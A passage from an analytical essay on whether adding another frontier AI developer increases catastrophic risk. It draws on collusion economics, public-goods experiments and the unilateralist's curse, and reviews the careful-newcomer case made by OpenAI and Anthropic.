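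Retaliation is harder for AI developers than for firms that can start a price war and later end it. A developer can retaliate only by racing, which puts everyone in more danger, including itself, and by then the developer that cheated may be too far ahead to catch.

The prospect of a breakthrough also makes agreement harder, because a firm that may soon drive its rivals out of the market, or be driven out itself, has less reason to protect future cooperation. Ivaldi and colleagues work this out for two firms. For N firms, the same reasoning gives a minimum δ of (1 − 1/N)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance in each period of a breakthrough that ends the arrangement. If ρ is 30%, two firms need a δ of 0.71 and three need 0.95. Four can't keep a deal at all, because they would have to value the next period more than the present one. The formula assumes that cheating doesn't affect the chance of a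 breakthrough, but a developer that breaks a pacing deal does so to get the breakthrough first.

Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because rivals can't easily see each other's research and its results are uncertain and slow to appear. A pacing agreement is collusion of this kind. But this pessimism also weakens the case against a newcomer, because a fourth developer can't spoil a deal that three already can't keep. Adding a developer does the most harm when the existing developers could only just keep a deal.

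How quickly the others react can matter more than how many there are. If a developer that cheats keeps its advantage for T months before anyone responds, the lowest workable δ, now measured per month, is the Tth root of 1 − 1/N. Two developers that take four months to react need a δ of 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.83 needed by six that react within a month. Agreement is easier for the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can change speed at any time.

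The prospect of a newcomer can also make agreement harder before it arrives. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in each period an outsider might enter for one period and wipe out the profits. If the chance of entry is 50%, two firms need a δ of 0.67, the same as three permanent firms would need. With dozens of neolabs hoping to reach the frontier, the existing developers may already doubt that they would benefit from restraint before a newcomer enters.

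So far every firm has been equally patient. Suppose instead that two firms have a δ of 0.8 and a third, which Ivaldi and colleagues call a maverick, has a δ of 0.5. The maverick would break an agreement to split the profit equally, but the others can keep it in by offering it a larger share. Each patient firm needs at least 20% of the profit to keep to the agreement, which leaves up to 60% for the maverick. That would be too little only if the maverick's δ were below 0.4. AI developers would have to find something comparable to offer, and they would be rewarding the least responsible member for its irresponsibility.

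### When one party breaks ranks

A cruder calculation leaves out incentives and assumes that each of N developers independently has a probability p of breaking the agreement at some point. The chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Developers | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 75% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 88% |
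| 4 | 34% | 76% | 94% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| 6 | 47% | 88% | 98% |

An extra developer raises the chance that the deal breaks by p(1 − p)^N, which is its own chance of breaking the deal multiplied by the chance that none of the N others does. This increase gets smaller as N grows. If each developer has a 10% chance of breaking the deal, the third adds eight percentage points to the risk and the sixth adds six. If each has a 50% chance, the sixth adds less than two, because at least one of the other five would almost certainly break the deal anyway.

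At p = 10%, going from three developers to four raises the chance of a breach by seven points. If a breach means a full race, and so raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 75% as before, the fourth developer adds about five points to that probability. In Gan's main scenario, it adds six points by speeding up the race, so the two harms are similar in size here. However, the 10% is invented, and the harm to an agreement counts only if there would have been an agreement.

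A reliable newcomer adds less risk. If a sixth developer with a 2% chance of breaking the agreement joins five with a 10% chance each, the chance of a breach rises from 41% to 42%. Adding a developer can't lower that chance unless the newcomer makes the others more reliable.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Developers may all face the same temptation, for instance when someone publishes a breakthrough that any of them could exploit. In the extreme case, they either all break the deal or all keep it, and the chance of a breach stays at 10% however many there are. But a developer may also break the deal because it expects another to, and then p rises with N. If a sixth developer raised everyone's p from 10% to 12%, the chance of a breach would be 54%, compared with 47% in the table.

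### When everyone means well

Good intentions would not bring p close to zero, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and each decides by its own judgement of whether the step would do more good than harm. The members all want what is best, but they make mistakes in judging it. The step goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, whatever the rest think, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

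In one of their examples, the members of a group are all unselfish, and the step they are considering has a true value of −1. Each member's estimate of that value has a random error averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 1, so nobody is biased towards acting, but each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one member takes it is 29% with two members, about 50% with four and 65% with six.

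Training a system that might escape human control could be a step of this kind, and so could founding another frontier developer. Among groups of researchers who consider whether the world would be better off if they started a laboratory, those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who overestimate the benefit.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, though he assumed other scientists were making the same discovery. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

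The same arithmetic applies to refusing. Suppose an agreement needs every developer's signature and is worth +1, but each developer has a 16% chance of misjudging it as harmful. With six developers, at least one refuses 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interest, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would do good.

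A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. If most possible steps have a value near zero, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate a step's value at more than 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. To make this correction, a developer needs to know roughly how many others could take the same step.

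A majority vote also works, and under it, adding developers makes a wrong decision less likely. If each developer has a 16% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three is wrong 7% of the time, and among five, 3% of the time. The damage comes from each developer's ability to go ahead alone, so extra developers improve the decision if they all obey the vote. But a developer might vote while planning to go ahead whatever the result, a possibility that Bostrom and colleagues raise about countries that could cool the planet by spraying aerosols.

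Scientists have sometimes deferred to a group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

The curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. But they also stand to make a lot of money if they judge their own systems to be safe, so their errors are likely to lean toward that judgment.

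Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a serious objection, that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that earlier societies may have deferred too much to authority, in which case a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. It would be hard to argue that frontier AI companies are too deferential, so they don't seem to need that correction.

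### Watching one another

Developers that don't trust each other will want to check that everyone is keeping to the agreement. If each pair has its own checking arrangement, N developers need N(N − 1)/2 arrangements. Five developers need 10 and six need 15, so the sixth adds five. If one inspector checks them all, the sixth adds a single inspection to the existing five. The amount of checking a newcomer adds therefore depends mostly on how the developers organise it, although a common inspector works only if they all trust it.

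Checks can also produce false alarms. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which two firms see only their own sales, and customers sometimes disappear for a period. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether the customers disappeared or its rival undercut it. If the firms always forgave a bad period, each would cheat and blame the market. So after every bad period, even one in which nobody cheated, they have to fight a price war long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

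An AI developer that suddenly pulls ahead might have broken the agreement or just had a good idea. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance every year of appearing to have broken the agreement when it hasn't. There would be at least one false alarm in 14% of years with three developers, and in 26% with six. If the others responded to every alarm by racing for a while, doubling the number of developers from three to six would nearly double how often they raced without cause.

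In some cases, better information would help more than having fewer developers. Ivaldi and colleagues note that cheating is easier to trace with figures for each firm than with industry totals, and that even detailed figures may be of little use if they arrive late. An inspector that reported on each developer's training runs within weeks would do much more to sustain an agreement than an annual survey would.

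### Experiments with small markets

Economists have tested the effect of the number of competitors by paying people to act as firms. In the most common version, called a Cournot market, each player chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Suppose production costs nothing and the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for each unit sold. Firms maximizing their combined profit would sell 50 units. If they competed, two firms would sell about 67 units in total, three would sell 75 and four would sell 80. These competitive totals are the Nash equilibria, so players who together produce less than the equilibrium total are showing some restraint.

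Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms in the same set-up. Pairs showed some collusion. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash amount. Groups of four and five never colluded and typically produced the Nash amount or more.

If AI developers behaved like these players, the third would already have removed most of the restraint, and a fourth would make little difference. A larger body of evidence suggests that the fourth matters too. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined the results of earlier experiments, ran two of their own with 368 participants, and found that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four.

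More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let their players continue for 1,200 periods, to test an earlier finding that competitive markets slowly become collusive. Pairs did become collusive, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently, and average production in the four-firm markets always stayed above the Nash amount.

Other replications had mostly similar results, according to the review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Roux and Thöni also found more collusion between two firms than among four when players couldn't punish each other. Waichman and colleagues found collusion more often in pairs than in groups of three, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when the players were managers.

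In all of these comparisons, the players had to cooperate without speaking. When Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) let groups of two, four and six exchange non-binding written messages, the number of firms no longer had a significant effect on the outcome. The messages increased profits more in larger groups, because larger groups did worse without them. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) had found that talking raises profits for any number of firms when they compete on price, although the gain doesn't grow steadily with the number of firms.

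This is the best evidence against the claim that one more developer makes agreement harder, because AI developers can talk to each other as far as competition law allows. It suggests that a newcomer mostly threatens unspoken restraint. It doesn't show that six AI companies could manage a pacing deal as easily as two, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant, and players who trust the wrong person lose only a few dollars.

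### Whether larger groups cooperate less

The best-known argument about group size comes from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. It concerns public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference to the total, so a selfish member contributes nothing and hopes that the others will. Olson concluded that small groups can provide public goods voluntarily but large groups hardly can. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, and each developer would contribute to it through restraint.

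Olson's critics object that he conflated the number of members with the amount each gets back from its own contribution. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) separated the two by comparing groups of four and ten. Members of the larger groups contributed less when each member's return was also lower, but no less, and if anything slightly more, when the return was the same.

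Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, then ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In most of them, each student received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A student could keep a token, which was worth one cent, or give it to the group, which earned every member, including the giver, a fixed fraction of a cent. When that fraction was 0.30, giving a token away cost the giver 0.7 cents but produced 1.2 cents for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of 100. Most students earned extra course credit instead of money, but a smaller set of experiments with cash gave similar results.

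At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more on average than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 for groups of 40, contributions fell over the ten rounds. So people give less when their own contribution benefits each member very little, as Olson argued, but a larger group alone isn't enough to make them give less.

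One possible reason is that large groups had much more to gain. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation earned each member an extra 10 cents per round in a group of four and an extra $14.50 in a group of 100. Isaac and colleagues found that this explained some of their results but not others.

The experiments give more reason to expect another AI developer to weaken cooperation if its arrival reduces how much danger each developer's restraint removes. That happens in Gan's main scenario, where the danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, and each accounts for an equal share of it. This is close to Olson's case. If each developer is instead a separate source of danger, one developer's restraint removes as much danger as it did before the newcomer arrived.

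Wang and Zudenkova (2014) found that a newcomer could even help cooperation. In their model, the same people contribute repeatedly to a public good, but sometimes a member is temporarily unable to. Adding members increases the temptation to free-ride, but it also has an effect that strengthens cooperation. In a small group, such as three frontier developers, the second effect is larger.

All of this is hard to apply to pacing because an ordinary public good can survive many free-riders. In two of the groups of 100, more than a third of the students gave nothing in the last round, many because they hadn't logged in. The tokens the others gave still paid out in full. A pacing agreement with that level of participation would fail if a single developer near the frontier can build the dangerous system by itself.

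## The case that a careful newcomer can help

People who found new AI companies usually disagree with the N versus N+1 argument's claim that a newcomer's intentions make no difference. They accept that they are adding a competitor, but say that a newcomer that gives more weight to safety than the existing developers do can reduce the danger by more than its competition increases it. Anthropic has made this case in the most detail.

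### What a careful newcomer is supposed to achieve

The case assumes that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. Anthropic believes that, if so, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers that care less about safety. The company calls this "a calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a sceptical forum commenter, quotes. The most direct benefit would be a careful group winning the race instead of a careless one.

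A careful newcomer might also help without winning the race. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* lists several ways. A company at the frontier can hire the best alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems follow intended goals. It has credibility with policymakers, so it gains a voice in the rules. Rivals also see that its safety practices work, and copy them. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems rather than to release products as fast as possible. This could influence even a rival that doesn't care about safety, because once one company has shown that a precaution is affordable, its competitors can hardly tell regulators or their own staff that it would ruin them.

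Then there is research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is to do safety research on frontier systems, and gives four reasons why smaller models won't do:

- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.
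- Researchers need to see how dangers and safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic adds that paying for access to somebody else's model isn't enough, because some of the work involves looking inside a model or retraining it. Amodei gives an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in one layer of a model's neural network that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model steered every conversation to the bridge. A customer who can only send questions and read answers can't run that experiment.

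This is a good argument for giving safety researchers full access to large models. It is a weaker argument for founding another company, because the researchers could work for an existing developer, or a developer could give outsiders access. The argument for a new company holds only if existing developers would refuse that access or neglect what the researchers found. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they had some basis for believing this.

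How much a careful newcomer can achieve also depends on how hard safety is. Anthropic says it doesn't know, and describes what it would do in each case. If safety is easy, little depends on Anthropic. If it is possible but takes a lot of work, the company would find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and warn the world, so that others could stop anyone from building such systems. In that case, beating a careless rival would achieve nothing, because the careful developer's system would be about as deadly, and only the warning could justify having joined the race.

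### When the benefit outweighs the harm

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three developers are equally likely to win the race and that each one's system would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is then 20%. A newcomer enters with a 25% chance of winning, and its system would have only a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk falls to (0.75 × 20%) + (0.25 × 5%), which is 16.25%. The newcomer would cancel this benefit if its entry also added 3.75 percentage points of risk.

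Now suppose the newcomer's arrival makes the other three hurry, so that each of their systems has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. The average is then (0.75 × 25%) + (0.25 × 5%), or 20%, so there is no longer any gain. If the other systems become more dangerous than that, the newcomer's arrival has raised the average risk.

More generally, if the newcomer wins with probability w, its system carries risk r and each existing developer's system carries risk R, the gain disappears once each existing developer's risk has risen by

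w(R − r)/(1 − w).

Precautions probably slow a developer down, so a careful newcomer may have less than an equal chance of winning. If it wins only 10% of the time, the average risk falls to 18.5%, and an increase of 1.7 percentage points in the other developers' risk would cancel the gain.

The benefit also depends on whose chances the newcomer takes. Suppose the three existing developers have risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, which still average 20%. The average falls to 13.75% if the newcomer takes its quarter of the chances entirely from the most dangerous developer, but only to 18.75% if it takes them entirely from the safest. A new safety-minded laboratory will probably recruit from the developers that already employed safety-minded people, which is the less helpful case.

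This argument assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If every developer builds a dangerous system and each is a separate source of risk, a careful newcomer doesn't reduce the existing risk just by entering. Three developers with a 20% risk each give a 49% chance of at least one disaster, and adding a fourth with a 5% risk raises it to 51%. To lower the total risk, the newcomer would have to make the others safer, for instance by giving them better safety methods.

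A careful newcomer does the most good by beating a careless rival when the winner takes nearly everything and can prevent others from building dangerous systems later. But a large prize also makes developers hurry when a rival appears. Defenders of entry therefore have to assume the same stakes when they estimate the benefits and the harms of adding a developer.

The calculation also leaves out the agreement claim. Suppose a common rule would cut the risk to 2%, and the three existing developers have a 30% chance of agreeing to one. If the newcomer doesn't make anyone hurry, it could lower that chance to 12% without raising the overall risk. But if the existing developers had an 80% chance of agreeing, the newcomer could lower it only to about 75%. A careful newcomer is therefore easier to defend when an agreement is already unlikely.

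### Why the sixth developer may matter less than the second

A sixth developer adds less risk than a second because it joins an existing race instead of starting one. In Gan's main scenario, the third developer likewise adds much more risk than the fourth.

The table combines this with the break-even calculation. In every row, the existing developers' systems carry a 20% risk, and the newcomer's carries a 5% risk and has an equal chance of winning. The increases in the second column are invented, but from the third developer on, they shrink at the same rate as in the simplest case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

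| The careful newcomer is the | Increase in each existing developer's risk | Increase that would cancel the gain | Average risk after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 points | 15 points | 27.5% |
| Third | 10 points | 7.5 points | 21.7% |
| Fourth | 5 points | 5 points | 20.0% |
| Fifth | 3 points | 3.75 points | 19.4% |
| Sixth | 2 points | 3 points | 19.2% |

On these numbers, a careful newcomer does harm as the second or third developer, makes no difference as the fourth, and helps slightly after that. The benefit stays small because a sixth developer has little chance of winning. A newcomer no safer than the others does harm in every row, because it makes developers hurry and brings no offsetting benefit.

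But every founder can use this reasoning, and if several groups each decide that one more developer hardly matters, their combined effect could be large. A sixth developer can also veto an agreement as effectively as a second could, although its veto matters less if another developer would have refused anyway.

### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The model mostly shows how additional companies do harm, but it also shows that adding a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed would provide a safer route to the technology and encourage private companies to be more cautious.

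The effect on private companies is surprising because a new rival would normally make them hurry. An example, separate from that model, shows how it could happen. Suppose a company values a catastrophe at −100, winning without one at 10, and losing without one at 0. Its own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so winning has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100), or −12. If an equally dangerous rival wins, the company's expected value is −20, so it would rather win. But if a public project with a 5% risk wins, the company's expected value is −5, so overtaking the project would leave it worse off. The company therefore has less reason to hurry as the public project becomes more likely to win.

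This depends on how much winning is worth. If it is worth 20 instead of 10, building the system first is worth −4, and the company will try to overtake even the careful project.

The same reasoning could apply to a careful private newcomer, but only if its rivals believed it was careful and didn't much mind losing to it, and frontier developers have tended to mind. A public project also wouldn't need customers or investors, so it could stay slow for longer, but a project far behind the frontier has little chance of winning. UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Whether such a project helps will depend on whether it gets close enough to the frontier for private companies to take it seriously, and whether the government still wants it to be cautious by then.

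### OpenAI as the careful alternative to Google

OpenAI's founders thought of it as a careful newcomer. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, then suggested that someone other than Google should build it first. In a February 2016 email, Musk urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, or DeepMind would beat them. Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit.

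On the day OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, the existing developer, was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay. Hiring researchers away from a rival can slow it down if the rival can't replace them, but in this case it seems to have started a bidding war.

OpenAI did overtake Google for a time, as its founders had hoped. But some of the people best placed to judge didn't think it had stayed careful. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said OpenAI had been founded with claims about building the technology the right way, and that he and his co-founders left because they didn't feel its leaders were taking safety seriously.

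There is good evidence that OpenAI's entry sped up at least one release. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but gave the public only limited access to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a little over two months later. This closely fits Hoffman's prediction that a credible competitor would take away the leader's slack, although Google may have been cautious earlier as much to protect its reputation and search business as for safety.

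OpenAI also advanced the technology directly. In 2019, several of its researchers worked out scaling laws, which predict how much AI systems improve when developers make them larger and train them on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic acknowledges that Amodei and other future founders of the company were on that team. So people who cared about safety helped to show others, including their rivals, that building bigger models would produce better AI.

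It is much harder to say how much sooner OpenAI's founding will bring dangerous AI. ChatGPT came seven years after the company was founded, and it relied on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had published. Someone else might have built a similar product a year or two later. OpenAI's founding is strong evidence that a newcomer can hasten product releases, but weaker evidence that OpenAI changed the date of any catastrophe.

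### Anthropic and the chatbot it held back

Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic with five others in 2021, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The best evidence that the new company was more careful than its rivals comes from its first year or two. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

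Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was about six months, and that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was or whether it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race". Because ChatGPT came out in the meantime, he thinks the decision had real commercial consequences. This is a company's account of its own good behaviour. But the delay gave OpenAI the chance to become the household name, which makes it less likely that Anthropic waited only to look responsible.

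Anthropic's waiting probably didn't slow the race much. OpenAI didn't wait, and within months Anthropic was competing with it. The episode illustrates the first premise of the N versus N+1 argument, that one developer's restraint protects nobody if another close to the frontier goes ahead.

Anthropic may even have hurried OpenAI into launching a chatbot before Anthropic had released anything itself. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders told employees they would have to launch one within weeks. If the rumours were an important reason for the rush, Anthropic helped start the race it was trying not to start. This is the most direct evidence that Anthropic's entry sped up a release, but it is one news report about one product, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to launch.

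Choi and colleagues describe how such a rush can happen. In their model of two companies deciding when to deploy AI, in some cases both deploying early and both waiting are equilibria. Which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The economists call the early outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. A company can learn whether its technology is safe by testing it privately or by watching what happens when a rival deploys. If private testing is more informative, a rival's early deployment makes the company keener to deploy early too. In that situation, a careful company can help by waiting, but only if its rival knows it is waiting. Anthropic kept its model private, so OpenAI's staff had heard only rumours.

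Its founders may also have made OpenAI less careful by leaving. In the break-even example, suppose the newcomer doesn't affect two of the three existing developers, but its founders leave the third with fewer people who care about safety. The third developer's risk could rise from 20% to 35% before the newcomer's benefit disappeared. So the departure would have to make that developer considerably riskier to outweigh the benefit, assuming the newcomer is much safer and has an equal chance of winning.

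Amodei described the years since the split as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But comparing the two companies can't show whether founding Anthropic was a good idea, because OpenAI might have behaved differently if Anthropic hadn't existed.

### Who followed whom on safety frameworks

The strongest evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger and the security and deployment measures the company would adopt as its models reached each one. Amodei compared the levels to the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months the other companies "all followed suit".

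OpenAI published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025, and xAI's was a draft. "Within a few months" is therefore accurate for OpenAI, a stretch for Google DeepMind, and wrong for Meta and xAI.

Rivals might have copied Anthropic, or they might all have been responding to the same outside pressure. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models and is now called METR, was promoting policies of this kind in 2023. That October, several leading companies published accounts of their safety policies at the request of the British government, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a third in February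 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that February.

The timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the governments' deadline mattered more for the companies that came later. Anthropic showed that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, and it gave its rivals a finished example to work from. But some kind of framework would probably have spread without Anthropic, perhaps a year later and with vaguer commitments. Amodei made a more modest claim in the same conversation, saying that Anthropic has often led but sometimes follows when another company does something good.

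Publishing a framework also doesn't prove that a company takes more precautions. A rival may copy the document to satisfy a government and carry on as before. A standard can also spread in a weaker form. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and a rival following its example could copy that too.

Anthropic's published research is a simpler benefit because it doesn't depend on rivals' promises. The company invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Amodei said that the work had no commercial value for the first four years and that Anthropic published all of it. Other developers could use it no matter how fiercely they competed. Some of the researchers had studied the inner workings of image-recognition models before they joined Anthropic, so part of this work might have happened without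 the company.

The evidence that a careful newcomer gains a voice in the rules is mixed. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for third-party evaluators inside AI companies and a slower pace of development. Altman and Musk quickly supported the proposal, and President Trump immediately rejected it, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. Altman and Musk probably would not have responded so fast to an academic who had never built a frontier model, but their support does not make the proposal a rule.

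### Every founder claims to be the careful one

Altman and Musk thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more responsible than OpenAI. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Artificially incautious* points out that he launched his own chatbot, Grok, just months later. Even if a founder's concern is sincere, outsiders may learn little from it about what the company will do.

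The break-even example shows how much this weakens the case. Suppose only one in three founders who claim to be careful will run a developer with a 5% risk, and the other two will run developers with the same 20% risk as everyone else. The expected risk of a self-described careful newcomer is then 15%. If it takes a quarter of the chances, the average risk falls from 20% to 18.75%, and the existing developers need to become only 1.7 points more dangerous to cancel the gain. If the founder were certain to be careful, canceling the gain would take an increase of five points.

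Because of the unilateralist's curse, founders should be even more sceptical of themselves. If other thoughtful people looked at the same opportunity and decided against it, a founder should count that as evidence against going ahead.

Defenders can reply that the objection is too broad, because some developers are more careful than others and treating them all alike would leave the frontier to people who don't worry about the risks. Outsiders can judge a company by what it gives up instead of what it says, so Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is better evidence of care than any mission statement. But investors and staff have to decide whether to support a company before it exists, when its founder has no such evidence to show.

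### What success does to a careful company

A newcomer that starts out careful may not stay careful. Training frontier models is expensive, and the customers and investors who pay for it want better products soon. Dubach reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from nothing to roughly $10 billion within three years, and that investors valued the company at $380 billion by February 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't guarantee that they will.

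Some of Anthropic's own staff think the company has given in to the pressure to race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left in September 2026 because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to build systems that would be difficult, if not impossible, to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, a head of alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%, GZERO Media reports.

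Commercial success can also make a company's warnings less persuasive. GZERO Media argues that Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from making their models sound all-powerful before they sell shares to the public, and that both have reason to want a slower pace while they struggle to finance and build data centres. Their concern may also be genuine, but when a company tries to influence the rules by warning about its own product, some people will think it is advertising.

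The usual reply is that revenue pays for safety research and a place at the frontier, and that a careful company can't help if it goes bankrupt. That is true, but the benefit depends on how much of its original caution the company keeps. If the newcomer's risk rises from 5% to 12%, the average risk in the example falls only to 18%, and an increase of 2.7 points in the others' risk cancels the gain. If the newcomer's risk rises to 20%, its entry no longer lowers the average at all.

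The drift can happen without anyone abandoning their principles. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic wanted its safety testing to be automatic and as fast as possible without losing rigour. That is a sensible aim, but when a competitor is about to release something, a company can see how fast its tests were much more easily than what they missed.

### A safety company that advances capabilities

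Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes chatbots both better behaved and much more useful. People have argued for years about whether it counts as safety research. Anthropic says it does, because later safety methods built on it and because showing that safer models are more valuable may encourage developers to invest in safety. That could be right, but more valuable models also bring more money into the race.

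In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research meant to make models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also acknowledged that a safety-minded company had to avoid accelerating dangerous technology, but that its most important research would suffer if excessive caution kept it far behind the frontier. Some people who spoke to Amodei in the early years understood him to say that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier forward at all, though some employees have since said this was never an explicit commitment.

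Even if a developer keeps its methods secret, rivals can still see its products. In late 2024, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the success rate on SWE-bench, a test in which models solve real programming problems, had risen from 3% to about 50%. Some of Anthropic's strongest engineers had found earlier coding models, including other companies', useless until the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet saved one of them hours of work. A rival that sees such a product learns what is possible and what customers will pay for.

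The research argument doesn't require Anthropic to be first, even if its defenders are right that its rivals would have reached the same point soon afterwards. Interpretability researchers need models reasonably close to the frontier, and could do most of their work on the second-best model in the world. To justify being ahead, the company has to argue that a careful developer should win instead of a careless one, and that argument fails if its lead makes the others hurry too much.

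## The case for fewer developers, or one

If another frontier developer makes the race more dangerous, removing one might make it safer. That depends on how the developer leaves the race. If it shuts down, its staff and computing power may go to its rivals, which can then move faster. If it merges with a rival, the two stop competing, but the merged company is larger than either was.

The case for merging developers is strongest when only one project remains. With no domestic rivals, its managers could stop to test a worrying system without losing customers to a competitor. The government would have only one organisation to inspect. And if the project were well ahead of its foreign rivals, it could give up part of its lead to work on safety.

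On Gan's numbers, the merger that leaves a single developer lowers the probability of catastrophe the most, from 53% to 6%, because a single developer would choose the same pace as developers under a common rule. But merging every Western developer would still leave a rival if a Chinese developer stayed close behind. If all the developers were equally capable, going from three Western developers and one Chinese developer to one of each would lower the probability only from 81% to 53%.

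Developers could merge without being nationalised. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a publicly traded company that buys its competitors with official backing, while the government agrees not to enforce competition law against it. Bostrom takes no side between one company and several, but points out that if one company refuses to sell a product because it would harm society, another can sell it instead, which is a reason to want very few.

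### Racing at home and racing with China

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one project with several in detail. It uses "Western" to mean mostly American, and considers getting to one project either by merging the existing ones or by shutting down all but the leader.

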